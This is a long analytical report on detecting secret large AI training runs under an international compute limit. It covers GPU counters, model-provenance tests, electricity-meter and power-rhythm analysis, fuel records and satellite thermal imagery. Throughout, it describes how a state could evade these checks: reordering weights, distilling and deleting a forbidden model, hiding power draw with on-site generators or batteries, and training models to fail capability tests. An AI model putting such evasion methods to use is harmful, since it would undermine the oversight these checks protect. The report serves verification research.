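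If a GPU signed its total time with the driver loaded, two readings 90 days apart would give the Verifier a firm upper limit on how long that GPU could have worked under the standard driver. This would be valuable for compute accounting if the Prover hadn't replaced the firmware that produces the count, but for an always-on cluster the limit would be the full 90 days. A counter of completed arithmetic operations would be far more informative, especially if it survived restarts and the GPU signed it. The Verifier also can't tell from signatures alone whether the Prover withheld a reading, so some proposals chain log entries together to make gaps visible.

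| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU energy total and program statistics | The Prover, in the driver | Seconds to minutes | Until the driver reloads | No, because resets are routine |
| GPU lifetime error counts and memory repairs | The Prover, in the GPU | NVIDIA's tool can't clear the lifetime counts; altered firmware might | The life of the GPU, apart from some displaced repairs | Probably, if the Verifier has earlier readings |
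| Drive hours and bytes written | The Prover, in the drive; sometimes the manufacturer has copies | Probably minutes with the right tools | The life of the drive | Yes against an outside copy; otherwise only if another log survives |
| Management controller's event log | The Prover | Seconds per server | Until the log fills, often months or years | Clearing may leave a dated entry |
| Scheduler and monitoring records | The Prover | Minutes, but copies and backups take longer to find | Minutes to years, depending on settings | Only if other records contradict them |
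| Cloud provider's records | The cloud company | The customer can't erase them | 90 days for administrative actions at Amazon | Yes, unless the provider cooperates with the Prover |

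## What a trained model reveals about its own training

A Prover can clear logs, restart machines and scrap drives without losing anything it wanted from a hidden training run. But the purpose of the run was to produce the finished weights, so the Prover has to keep at least one copy of them for as long as it wants to use the model. Every use exposes the model to engineers who could leak it or customers who can question it.

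Inspectors would still struggle to find that copy by searching, because the example run's weights fit on one drive. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that people may copy a forbidden model undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs, since inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. A model with a trillion weights would need more than 80 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. A Verifier is more likely to get the model from a whistleblower or an intelligence service, or to come across it as a product.

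The tests an inspector can run depend on their access to the model. An inspector who has the weights can compare them directly with another model's, while one with query access can only send text and study the replies, sometimes along with the probability the model gave to each possible next token.

### Estimating computation from size and performance

A weight file and the program that runs it show how big a model is and how many of its weights take part in each prediction. That gives the computation per token, which is 6 trillion FLOP in the example run. The file doesn't show how many tokens the model trained on, so an inspector has to estimate the number from the model's performance.

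Scaling laws are formulas for this relationship. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted one to about 400 language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. For the example run, the formula gives a loss of about 1.805. With half the data, and so half the computation, it gives 1.822, an increase of only 1%. An inspector could measure the loss and solve for D, but cleaner data or a better training method could easily change the loss by more than 1%.

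Researchers can also estimate a model's training computation from its test scores. They fit a curve of score against computation for models whose computation they know, then use it to find the computation that matches the model's score (Epoch AI, *Estimation*). Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10^24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation. The test has 198 questions, so a model that answers 60% correctly has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which alone changes the estimate by a factor of two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reduces this noise by combining 38 tests into one capability score.

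Better algorithms are a bigger problem than noise. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability C to its training computation F by

C = k × ln F + b,

where k is the gain from extra computation and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. An inspector who knows C can't find F without b, and b rises over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no fall at all to a fiftyfold one.

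Suppose inspectors obtain a model that performs as well as one trained a year earlier with 10^26 FLOP. The central estimate of the new model's training compute is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^24 to 10^26. If the agreed limit were 10^25 FLOP, the Prover could have used anywhere from a fifth of the limit to ten times the limit. Unpublished algorithms would widen the range, and so would models that score higher when given longer to reason, because the extra reasoning improves scores without extra training.

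Epoch AI's least certain estimates have a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. An estimate that uncertain would have to exceed 3 × 10^26 FLOP before the whole interval lay above a limit of 10^25 FLOP, so the example run would probably not stand out. Unexpected capability could justify an inspection, but it is weak evidence of a violation. Poor scores don't prove compliance either, because the Prover could train a model to fail known tests.

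### Testing descent from the weights

Tests of whether one model was derived from another are much more precise, because they compare two particular models instead of one model with a general trend. Training starts from random weights, and the finished weights retain traces of them. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Their order is therefore set arbitrarily by the random starting weights, and ordinary training preserves it.

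Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this order as follows:

1. They pair each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the same layer of the other.
2. They check whether the partners are in the same positions. In related models they mostly are, while in unrelated models the pairing is random.
3. They calculate a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well by chance, and combine the results across layers.

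The test's p-value is exact whatever data the models trained on. If inspectors flag only pairs with p-values below one in a million, they will wrongly flag one unrelated pair in a million. Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test found all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had trained on 750 billion further tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

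A Prover could defeat this test by reordering the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that compares two sets of signals within each layer. A Prover would have to reorder both sets in the same way to keep the model working. This version still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 main layers from scratch. Its results are not guaranteed to be exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed much like true p-values.

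Neither version shows which model came first. That could matter if a Prover described a suspicious model as a small update of a permitted one, when the permitted model was a weakened copy of the suspicious one. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, determine which came first using a third related model. Separate rounds of further training usually move the weights in different directions, so two descendants lie in nearly unrelated directions from their parent. From one descendant, the parent and the other descendant lie in partly the same direction, because reaching either first requires undoing that descendant's own training. On 176 models, the method picked the right parent 95.3% of the time. The right answers were taken from developers' declarations on a model-sharing site, and a Prover might declare something false.

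### Testing descent through queries

An inspector without the weights can look for wrong answers that a suspect model shares with the original model it may derive from. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do. In one example with 40 such questions, a related model gave the original's answer to 39 and an unrelated model to 10. The inspector needs the original's token probabilities to choose the questions, but only text replies from the suspect. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test, but a Verifier can't assume this of a state's model.

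Nikolic and colleagues published another query test in 2025. It compares how often two models choose the same next token with how often unrelated models do. Li and colleagues repeated the test on their own collection of models, and it correctly identified 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Researchers designed these tests mainly for developers who suspect that someone has copied their model, so the priority was avoiding false matches. A Verifier would often need to avoid missed matches instead, because it would test a newly found model against every declared model, and a lack of any match would suggest a secret run. A missed match could then lead to a false accusation. At a false-match rate of 1%, Zhang and colleagues detected 87.8% of related pairs, so about one in eight honest descendants of a declared model would look unrelated to it.

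The Verifier would also have to test public models, since the Prover could have downloaded one. Testing more candidates produces more false matches unless the method corrects for the number tested. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that returns a short list of likely relatives with a chosen level of confidence. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. But the candidates cannot include an ancestor that the Prover has kept secret.

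### Testing the order of the training data

A training transcript allows a more specific test, because language models fit text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measure the probability a model assigns to passages from a transcript and correlate it with the order in which the passages appeared. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance, so the test's p-value is exact too.

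The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample. A correlation r measured over n passages is about r × √n standard errors from zero, and a p-value of 10^-8 requires about 5.6 standard errors. With 64-token passages, detecting a correlation of 0.1 at that level takes about 200,000 tokens of queries, and detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 20 million. Comparing the results with those of an unrelated model can cut the number of queries tenfold.

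| Test | Access to the suspect model | What else the inspector needs | Unrelated models wrongly matched | Related models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Weights | The other model's weights | As few as the inspector chooses | 69 of 69 pairs |
| Nikolic and colleagues, repeated by Li and colleagues | Queries | Queries to the other model and to unrelated ones | 1 in 2,400 | 146 of 160 pairs |
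| Zhang and colleagues | Text replies | The other model's token probabilities | 1% | 87.8% of pairs |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities, or estimates from replies | The ordered transcript | As few as the inspector chooses | All but six of more than 40 models, at a p-value of 10^-8 or less |

Kuditipudi and colleagues have already used the test to find a false record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, was trained on data without duplicates. They found that the model matched the order of the original data, which includes duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60. The error was presumably innocent, but a Verifier could use the same comparison to check whether a declared transcript produced the model that a company sells.

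A match with the transcript shows that the declared run is part of the model's history. This trace is hard to erase, since one model still matched the transcript of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens. For the same reason, a match can't rule out that the Prover secretly trained the model much further after the declared run.

The Prover also supplies the transcript, and could write it after the run, choosing a data order that fits the model. The Verifier would therefore need the Prover to commit to the order before the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines how the data is shuffled. It also tests whether a model was trained on particular data by exploiting the model's temporary tendency to fit recent examples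 too closely. These checks caught all the attacks known from earlier research on proving that training took place, though some of them require saved checkpoints and re-running parts of the declared run.

If the Verifier has only text that a model wrote, evidence of the order of its training data is much weaker. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed as few as 320, but the Verifier had to retrain copies of a very small model on reshuffled data. In that second version, the signal disappeared after the suspect model was trained further on about 1% as much data as the original run used.

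### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, a large number of questions and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student gains some of the teacher's ability with much less computation but inherits none of its weights, so the weights don't link it to the teacher. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their estimates because distillation distorts the relationship between capability and computation.

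A Prover could also escape this dilemma by training a large forbidden model, distilling it into a smaller one and deleting the original. The smaller model would keep only some of the original's ability, but its own training might be within the limit.

A Prover can also use distillation as an excuse, attributing a model's surprising ability to a foreign teacher. Inspectors can sometimes check this claim. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a student with an earlier version of itself to see which teacher's answers have become more probable. This method identified the right teacher, out of four candidates, for all 19 students in controlled experiments. Without the earlier version, the same measure never identified two of the three teachers. The students were small, with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, and each had only one teacher.

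Other methods of detecting distillation need different evidence. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights but not the teacher's. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only text from the student and the candidate teachers, and works even after the student has trained further. *TextSeal* (2026) shows that a watermark, a statistical pattern that the developer adds to the teacher's output, can carry over to students. If the claimed teacher had a reliable watermark and the student showed no sign of it, the Prover's explanation would look doubtful. But a secret teacher that the Prover has deleted would be neither watermarked nor among the candidates.

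### Time and place

None of these methods can establish when or where a run took place. If a model reliably describes events from June, some of its training must have happened after June, but most of it could have happened years earlier, perhaps before the agreement took effect. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's internal signals reflect the order of six successive stages of further training. Even if inspectors could extend this to a whole run, they would learn the order of the stages but not their dates. The weights also don't identify the building or chips used, so a Prover could say that it trained the model legally before the limit or obtained it from abroad.

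However, a model can cast doubt on facility records that list a forbidden run under an innocent name. If the Prover uses a powerful language model that matches no declared transcript and no public ancestor, inspectors have good reason to doubt the declarations, but they still have to find out which one is false.

| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
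|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The Prover and anyone with a copy | Minutes per copy, but erasing them all gives up the model | As long as someone keeps a copy | Changes to the weights often leave signs of descent |
| Signs of descent | Whoever holds the weights; partly visible through queries | Reordering units quickly defeats the exact test; no quick way to defeat the second version is known | As long as the weights; they survived 750 billion tokens of further training | The second version detects relatives despite reordering |
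| Signs of training order | Whoever holds the weights; visible through queries | Further training weakens them; the three models with the weakest signs had also lost much of their quality | As long as the weights; they survived 2.3 trillion tokens of further training | An invented transcript may not show without an earlier commitment |
| Capability | Anyone who can query the model | The Prover can cut off access at once | As long as the model is in use | Deliberately poor scores may not show |

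## Electricity meters and grid operator records

The company that sells a data center its power usually keeps its own record of how much it delivered, so evidence of electricity use, unlike the records inside the Prover's machines, also exists elsewhere. By Scher and Thiergart's figure, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the example run would use about 90 gigawatt-hours over 29 days, which the power company would bill for.

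### Who measures the power

The meters closest to the chips belong to the data center's operator. They sit in racks, power supplies and switchboards, and software typically collects their readings every few seconds or minutes. The utility owns the billing meter, which records the energy delivered in each fixed interval. Many large sites also send live readings to a control room every few seconds so that engineers can keep the grid stable. The grid operator uses the billing data for settlement, the process of working out who owes money to whom.

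The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state and settles accounts in 15-minute intervals. It collects data directly from some meters, according to its *Data Acquisition and Aggregation* (2024). Under an older edition of its rules, *Protocols* (2010), the local utility supplied the readings for ordinary customers.

ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) requires the meters that ERCOT reads directly to meet accuracy class 0.2, meaning roughly that their error stays within 0.2%. The transformers that scale down the current and voltage for the meter may each add an error of up to 0.3%. If all three errors were in the same direction, a reading of 130 megawatts would be wrong by about 1 megawatt, the draw of some 800 H100s. That error is too small to conceal a training run on 100,000 chips.

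Great Britain's electricity market settles in half-hour intervals. Sites with peak demand above 100 kilowatts need meters that record electricity use every half hour, and the largest connections need meters about as accurate as those in Texas.

Rules on how long to keep electricity data vary. The Texas Administrative Code's *Report of Loads and Resources* requires customers of the transmission network to keep the documents behind their annual load reports for five years, but those documents need not include every 15-minute reading. For one narrow kind of record, the calculated consumption of equipment at battery plants, ERCOT (2024) requires the owner to store at least 45 days of 15-minute data. Britain's settlement code has long required companies to keep readings for 28 months and an archive for 40 months. An inspector who visited once a year could use the British records, but 45 days of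 data would leave gaps even if the inspector visited every 90 days.

### Why outside records are harder to rewrite

To change a billed reading everywhere, a Prover would have to alter the meter's memory, the utility's database, the grid operator's copy and the accounts of the company that sold the power. These records also have to balance, because the energy power plants deliver equals the energy customers use plus losses. ERCOT analyzes the unexplained remainder every year, but that check is too coarse to expose one site. Average demand in Texas exceeds 50,000 megawatts, and the example run would add about a quarter of one percent. A balance for a single substation would be much more sensitive.

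Tampering with the meter itself may also leave evidence. The meters that ERCOT reads must log any loss of power, reprogramming, clock change or use of test mode, and transmit the log when ERCOT collects their data. However, ERCOT accepts meter passwords of only four characters, which would not stop a state. ERCOT's *Nodal Protocols* (2016) also describes how ERCOT edits and estimates data before settlement, so a Verifier should ask for the original readings, or it could mistake an estimate for a measurement.

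These protections depend on the utility and the Prover having different interests. The Chinese state owns the country's two main grid companies and could order both to change their records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which limits its use between adversaries. Privately owned utilities would help only if the Verifier had a right to their data. In Texas, a state rule reproduced by Justia requires the grid operator, ERCOT, to publish demand only in aggregate and forbids it to disclose competitively sensitive consumption data.

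Official power data can still contradict a government's claims. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used energy consumption to argue that China exaggerated its economic growth. But a Prover would know why inspectors wanted its meter readings, while a government may not expect economists to use its energy statistics this way.

### Telling training from inference by load shape

A large training run keeps its chips busy day and night, while demand for inference rises and falls with user activity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as similar to a steady industrial load at hourly resolution, and inference as having strong daily and weekly patterns. Settlement data preserve this difference at both 15-minute and hourly intervals.

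The difference between training and inference may be small, though. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) compares them by load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. The load factor is 98.68% for its training profile, 92.28% for its inference profile, and 95.38% for a mixture of the two. At a site that peaks at 130 megawatts, training would average 128 megawatts and inference 120. All three profiles are synthetic because measured ones are hard to get.

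*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) explains that large cloud companies rarely disclose their loads, so the researchers measured individual jobs on H100s every tenth of a second and used a model to scale the results up to a whole facility. They also cite an earlier study of cloud data centers that found a wider gap between training and inference. At its peaks, training left about 3% of the available power unused, while inference left about 21%. None of these works tests how often an inspector with 15-minute data would correctly identify training, so the accuracy of this method is unknown.

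Like chip wear, these data are stronger evidence against a claim that the chips were idle than against a claim that they were running inference. The example run would raise the site's consumption by perhaps 100 megawatts for about 2,800 consecutive 15-minute intervals. If the Prover claimed that the chips were running inference, total consumption might look normal, and only its pattern over time would be suspicious. The total also cannot show how much computation took place, because power alone places only a weak limit on hidden computation, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

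Operators often build a site for either training or inference, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), so a flat load at a declared inference site would need an explanation. One innocent explanation is that the operator runs training jobs on the power that inference leaves unused, which *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) proposes as a service to the grid. A Prover could use the same spare power for a forbidden run, but that power averages only 10 megawatts at the 130-megawatt site with the synthetic inference profile, so the example run would take about a year.

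### The rhythm of synchronized training

Training is more distinctive on a scale of seconds, because its chips compute and wait in step, which makes their power use swing. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled these swings because they can disturb a whole grid. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and power drops by about 30% between calculations, which would be about 39 megawatts for the example run.

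Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a test for this rhythm:

1. A program divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the frame's median.
3. It looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about. Each step up or down in frequency costs one point.
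4. It averages the score of the best path over the frames. If the average exceeds a threshold that only 1% of inference traces reach, the program reports training.

The score is thus

V = (sum of the log strengths along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames.

The test allows the path to bend because the cycles of a real run vary in length. An overheated chip or a congested link can slow every cycle for hours. In simulations, the test detected at least 96% of training runs however much the rhythm drifted, while a test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift and 23% with moderate drift.

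These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds it was no better than chance. Control-room data that arrive every few seconds are therefore too slow.

Settlement data are recorded at even longer intervals. Averaging over a time τ shrinks a rhythm of frequency f by a factor of at least π × f × τ. The example run repeats its loop every 2.5 seconds (0.4 times a second), so a 15-minute average reduces the 39-megawatt swing to less than 35 kilowatts. With only one reading every 15 minutes, the remaining swing can't be recognized as a rhythm. Half-hourly and hourly data lose even more.

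One kind of existing record, the recording of grid disturbances, is fast enough. The US standard for these recordings requires some instruments to store at least 30 readings a second so that engineers can reconstruct faults. Vercellino and colleagues mention a 2024 fault in Virginia after which 1.5 gigawatts of data-center load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds. But the standard covers only selected points on the grid and requires the data to remain available for only 10 days. With R = 10, a Prover that started the example run just after a visit would escape detection unless the next visit came within 39 days.

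| Record | Usual interval | Keeps the daily pattern | Keeps the training rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's own meters | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Rarely |
| Control-room readings | A few seconds | Yes | No |
| Disturbance recorders | 1/30 second | For 10 days | For 10 days |
| Texas settlement data | 15 minutes | Yes | No |
| British settlement data | 30 minutes | Yes | No |
| Monthly bill | A month | No | No |

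A Verifier could install its own fast meter and keep the readings indefinitely, since two four-byte readings a second add up to only 250 megabytes a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power meters among the sensors that could be added to existing data centers, but lists suitable designs and tamper-proof enclosures as open problems.

A Prover that knew about the meter could try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to do this, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was very effective. The strongest version escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but after a full day of readings the test had caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In experiments with a very small model, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.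 If that held for the example run, the run would take 56 days instead of 29, giving inspectors more time to arrive before it ended.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the power traces are simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they devised the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. The test also detects a regular rhythm whatever its cause, so inference in large batches or permitted training may trigger it. A much faster cluster could fall outside the test's range. A million chips would complete the example run's loop four times a second if the batches stayed the same size, so the Verifier would have to search higher frequencies with a faster meter.

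Experiments on real hardware have so far used sensors much closer to the chip than electricity meters are. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28–69%. The most effective disguise reduced detection to 48–88%, but adding a check for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised it to at least 98%. All the recordings came from a single GPU, and a Verifier would need physical access to install such probes in a data center.

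### Generators, batteries and shared connections

A site that makes its own electricity may hardly appear in the utility's records. If a generator and a data center share a connection, settlement may count only the difference between what one produces and the other uses, which RTO Insider notes can reduce the volume of energy in settlement. With this netting, a data center that used 130 megawatts beside a plant that produced 130 would show a net draw of zero. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside a power plant among the ways to evade energy monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that policies under which data centers bring their own generation could make off-grid power normal, so such a site might not look unusual.

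Batteries can smooth out a training run's power swings before they reach the meter, but they can't power a month-long run by themselves, because the energy to charge them has to come from somewhere. Flattening the example run's swings would take only a few kilowatt-hours of storage, although the equipment would have to handle tens of megawatts. Grid engineers already want data centers to smooth their loads, so a battery isn't evidence of concealment. Kimpson and colleagues propose putting a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

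When several customers share a grid connection, the utility's meter records only their combined consumption. One substation may serve several companies, and many data centers rent space to different customers. Vercellino and colleagues note that the owners of such buildings often know little about the power each rack or server uses. A training run on 10,000 H100s would add about 13 megawatts to the total, but the meter couldn't show which customer had used it.

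### Fuel, gas meters and emission permits

Most on-site generators burn fuel, and fuel deliveries leave records. At 40% efficiency, the example run would need about 21 million cubic meters of natural gas or 22 million liters of diesel. The diesel would fill about 640 large tanker trucks, or 22 a day, and the suppliers would have invoices for it. Gas deliveries are less visible, but the pipeline company meters them for billing, usually by the hour or day. The meter readings could show that a power plant ran for a month, but not what the electricity was used for.

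Emission permits are weaker evidence because they limit what a plant may burn or emit but don't record what it did. If a permit requires a log of operating hours, the operator usually keeps the log. Some large US power plants also measure emissions with instruments in their chimneys and report the hourly data to the federal government, but a plant that serves only its own site may be exempt. A permit can also come after a plant starts running. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center for about a year before the county approved 15 of them in July 2025. Thermal images can help show which turbines are running.

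Some power sources leave no regular fuel record. Solar panels need no fuel, and a naval reactor can run for many years without refueling. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for the example run.

### New rules and surveys in 2025 and 2026

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, regulates large electricity users. It applies to new loads of 75 megawatts or more, so it would cover a new site for the example run's 100,000 H100s. Applicants must disclose their backup generators, and sites that connect after 2025 must be able to reduce their demand in an emergency. A Verifier can use the disclosures to check a site's declared size and generators, but the law is meant to keep the grid reliable, not to preserve a history of each site's work.

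The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles national energy statistics, began three pilot surveys of data centers in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about the energy sources, electricity consumption and servers of at least one site. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the legal authority for the pilots requires participation to be voluntary. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the agency planned a mandatory survey once the pilots ended, no later than 30 September.

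A mandatory survey could meet resistance. Laila Kearney of Reuters reports that the U.S. Energy Information Administration halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued. The European Union already requires data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year, but exempts those used only for defense or civil protection.

Annual figures would be of limited use for detecting a hidden run. A site that draws 130 megawatts all year uses about 1,140 gigawatt-hours, and the example run accounts for 8% of that. If the run replaced permitted work, the annual total might not change. The surveys would be more useful for finding sites that the Prover never declared or generators that the utility's meter doesn't cover.

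| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site's own power readings | The Prover | Minutes, plus the time to find backups | Weeks to years, depending on settings | Yes, if they contradict the utility's records |
| Billing and settlement data | The utility and grid operator | It can't alone; a state that controls both could order it | Months to years; at least 28 months under Britain's long-standing rule | Usually, unless every holder cooperates |
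| Disturbance recordings | The owner of the grid equipment | It can't without the owner's help | At least 10 days under the US standard | Possibly, if nearby instruments disagree |
| Readings from the Verifier's own meter | The Verifier | It can't | As long as the Verifier keeps them | Yes, if the meter resists tampering; a battery can still hide the rhythm |
| Gas and fuel records | Suppliers and the Prover | It can't erase suppliers' copies without their help | Probably years, as business records | Often, if deliveries, invoices and gas readings disagree |
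| Permits and survey answers | Government agencies and the Prover | A state could withdraw or alter them | Usually years | Only if inspections or other records contradict them |

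## Archived satellite and thermal images

A government can't order a foreign satellite operator to delete a photograph the way it can order its own grid company to change meter data. Some satellites photograph nearly all of the world's land on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. An inspector who first hears of a building in December may therefore find archived pictures of it from June.

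Archived images can last for decades, so the time between inspectors' visits matters little. But heat and vapor disappear soon after the chips stop, and a satellite can record them only if it passes in clear weather during the run. The earlier formulas for the timing of visits therefore apply with R = 0 and the time between usable images in place of I.

Wasil and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA already routinely use satellite images to check what states have declared and to plan inspections. Private analysts have also used commercial images to spot new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

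### What the archives contain

Optical cameras record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud, but their images show shapes rather than heat. Thermal sensors record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. They work at night but not through cloud.

| System | Smallest detail | Time between passes | Start of archive |
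|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat, optical (US government) | 15–30 m | 8 days with two satellites | 1972, with coarser early images |
| Planet's small satellites, optical (commercial) | 3–4 m | About a day | About 2017 for daily coverage |
| Sentinel-1, radar (European Union) | About 20 m | 6–12 days | 2014 |
| Landsat, thermal | 100 m | 8 days | Early 1980s |
| ECOSTRESS, thermal (NASA, on the International Space Station) | About 70 m | 1–5 days, at varying hours | 2018 |
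| HotSat-2, thermal (SatVu, commercial) | 3.5 m | Depends on orders | Only sites that customers ordered |

The daily optical images are detailed enough to show when a large building, its substation and its rows of coolers were built. Sharper commercial images, which show details well under a meter across, could reveal individual cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment, according to Wasil and colleagues. But satellites usually take the sharpest images only when someone orders them, so there may be few of a site that nobody was interested in.

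Thermal archives have a similar gap. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Landsat covers everything at 100 meters, while HotSat-2 offers 3.5 meters by day and night. By a rough calculation, if the example run's 130 megawatts left the building in air 20 °C warmer than the surroundings and moving at 5 meters per second, the vents would need a total area of about 1,100 square meters. HotSat-2 would cover them with about 90 pixels. In Landsat's thermal images, they would fill a ninth of one pixel and raise its average temperature by about 2 °C, or by half a degree if spread over four pixels. Landsat normally passes in the morning, when two ordinary roofs in the sun can differ by more than that.

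Archived thermal images can reveal small temperature differences long afterward if the differences persist. *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026) uses Landsat images from 1997 to 2024 to trace underground burning at a dump in Chorzów, Poland. Clusters of two to five pixels were about 1 °C warmer than their surroundings, and the warm area stayed in the southern part of the dump from 1999 onward. However, the study highlights only eight dates in 26 years. That is enough to follow a fire that smolders for decades, but a month-long training run could easily fall between those dates.

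Weather and fire satellites pass overhead more often but record even less detail. *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) lists the resolution of MODIS, a widely used instrument, as 1 kilometer. Flames stand out even in pixels that large because they are hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding ground, but the vents in the example would raise a pixel's average temperature by about 0.02 °C.

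### Estimating capacity and activity

Coolers usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where analysts can count them and estimate how much heat they could remove. This estimate sets an upper limit on the power the chips can draw for long periods, provided that no cooling is hidden. In January 2026, Epoch AI used this approach to dispute Elon Musk's claim that Colossus 2, an xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached one gigawatt. Satellite images suggested that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI said this was too little to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter.

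The gap was so wide that the conclusion would hold even if the true cooling capacity were twice the estimate. A Verifier would often need more precision, for instance to tell whether a site declared at 100 megawatts could support 130. Cooling estimates also go out of date quickly at a growing site. By September, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts.

Capacity doesn't show whether the chips were working. For other industries, the Climate TRACE coalition estimates activity from images to calculate greenhouse gas emissions. According to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025), the coalition trains machine-learning models on facilities whose activity is known from measurements or reports, then applies them worldwide. A Verifier could try the same with data centers, using warm exhaust or vapor plumes as the signal. It would first need trustworthy power readings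 from many sites, and a model trained on data from cooperative operators might fail on a building designed to give misleading signals.

Plumes are an unreliable signal. They come from cooling systems that evaporate water, and they are easiest to see in cold, humid air. A data center that cools its water in closed pipes by blowing air over them with fans produces no plume.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

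Thermal images of an AI site have contradicted an official account. xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. In January 2025 the company applied for permits for 15 turbines, according to Gas Outlook. But aerial photographs from March showed 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts, more than three times what the example run needs. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, obtained the photographs with help from SouthWings, a volunteer pilot group, according to the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*.

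Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said after talking to xAI that the company was using only 15 of the 35 turbines, the local television station WREG reported. PC Gamer's *Musk's Colossus data center for Grok* quotes him as saying the others were "stored on the site".

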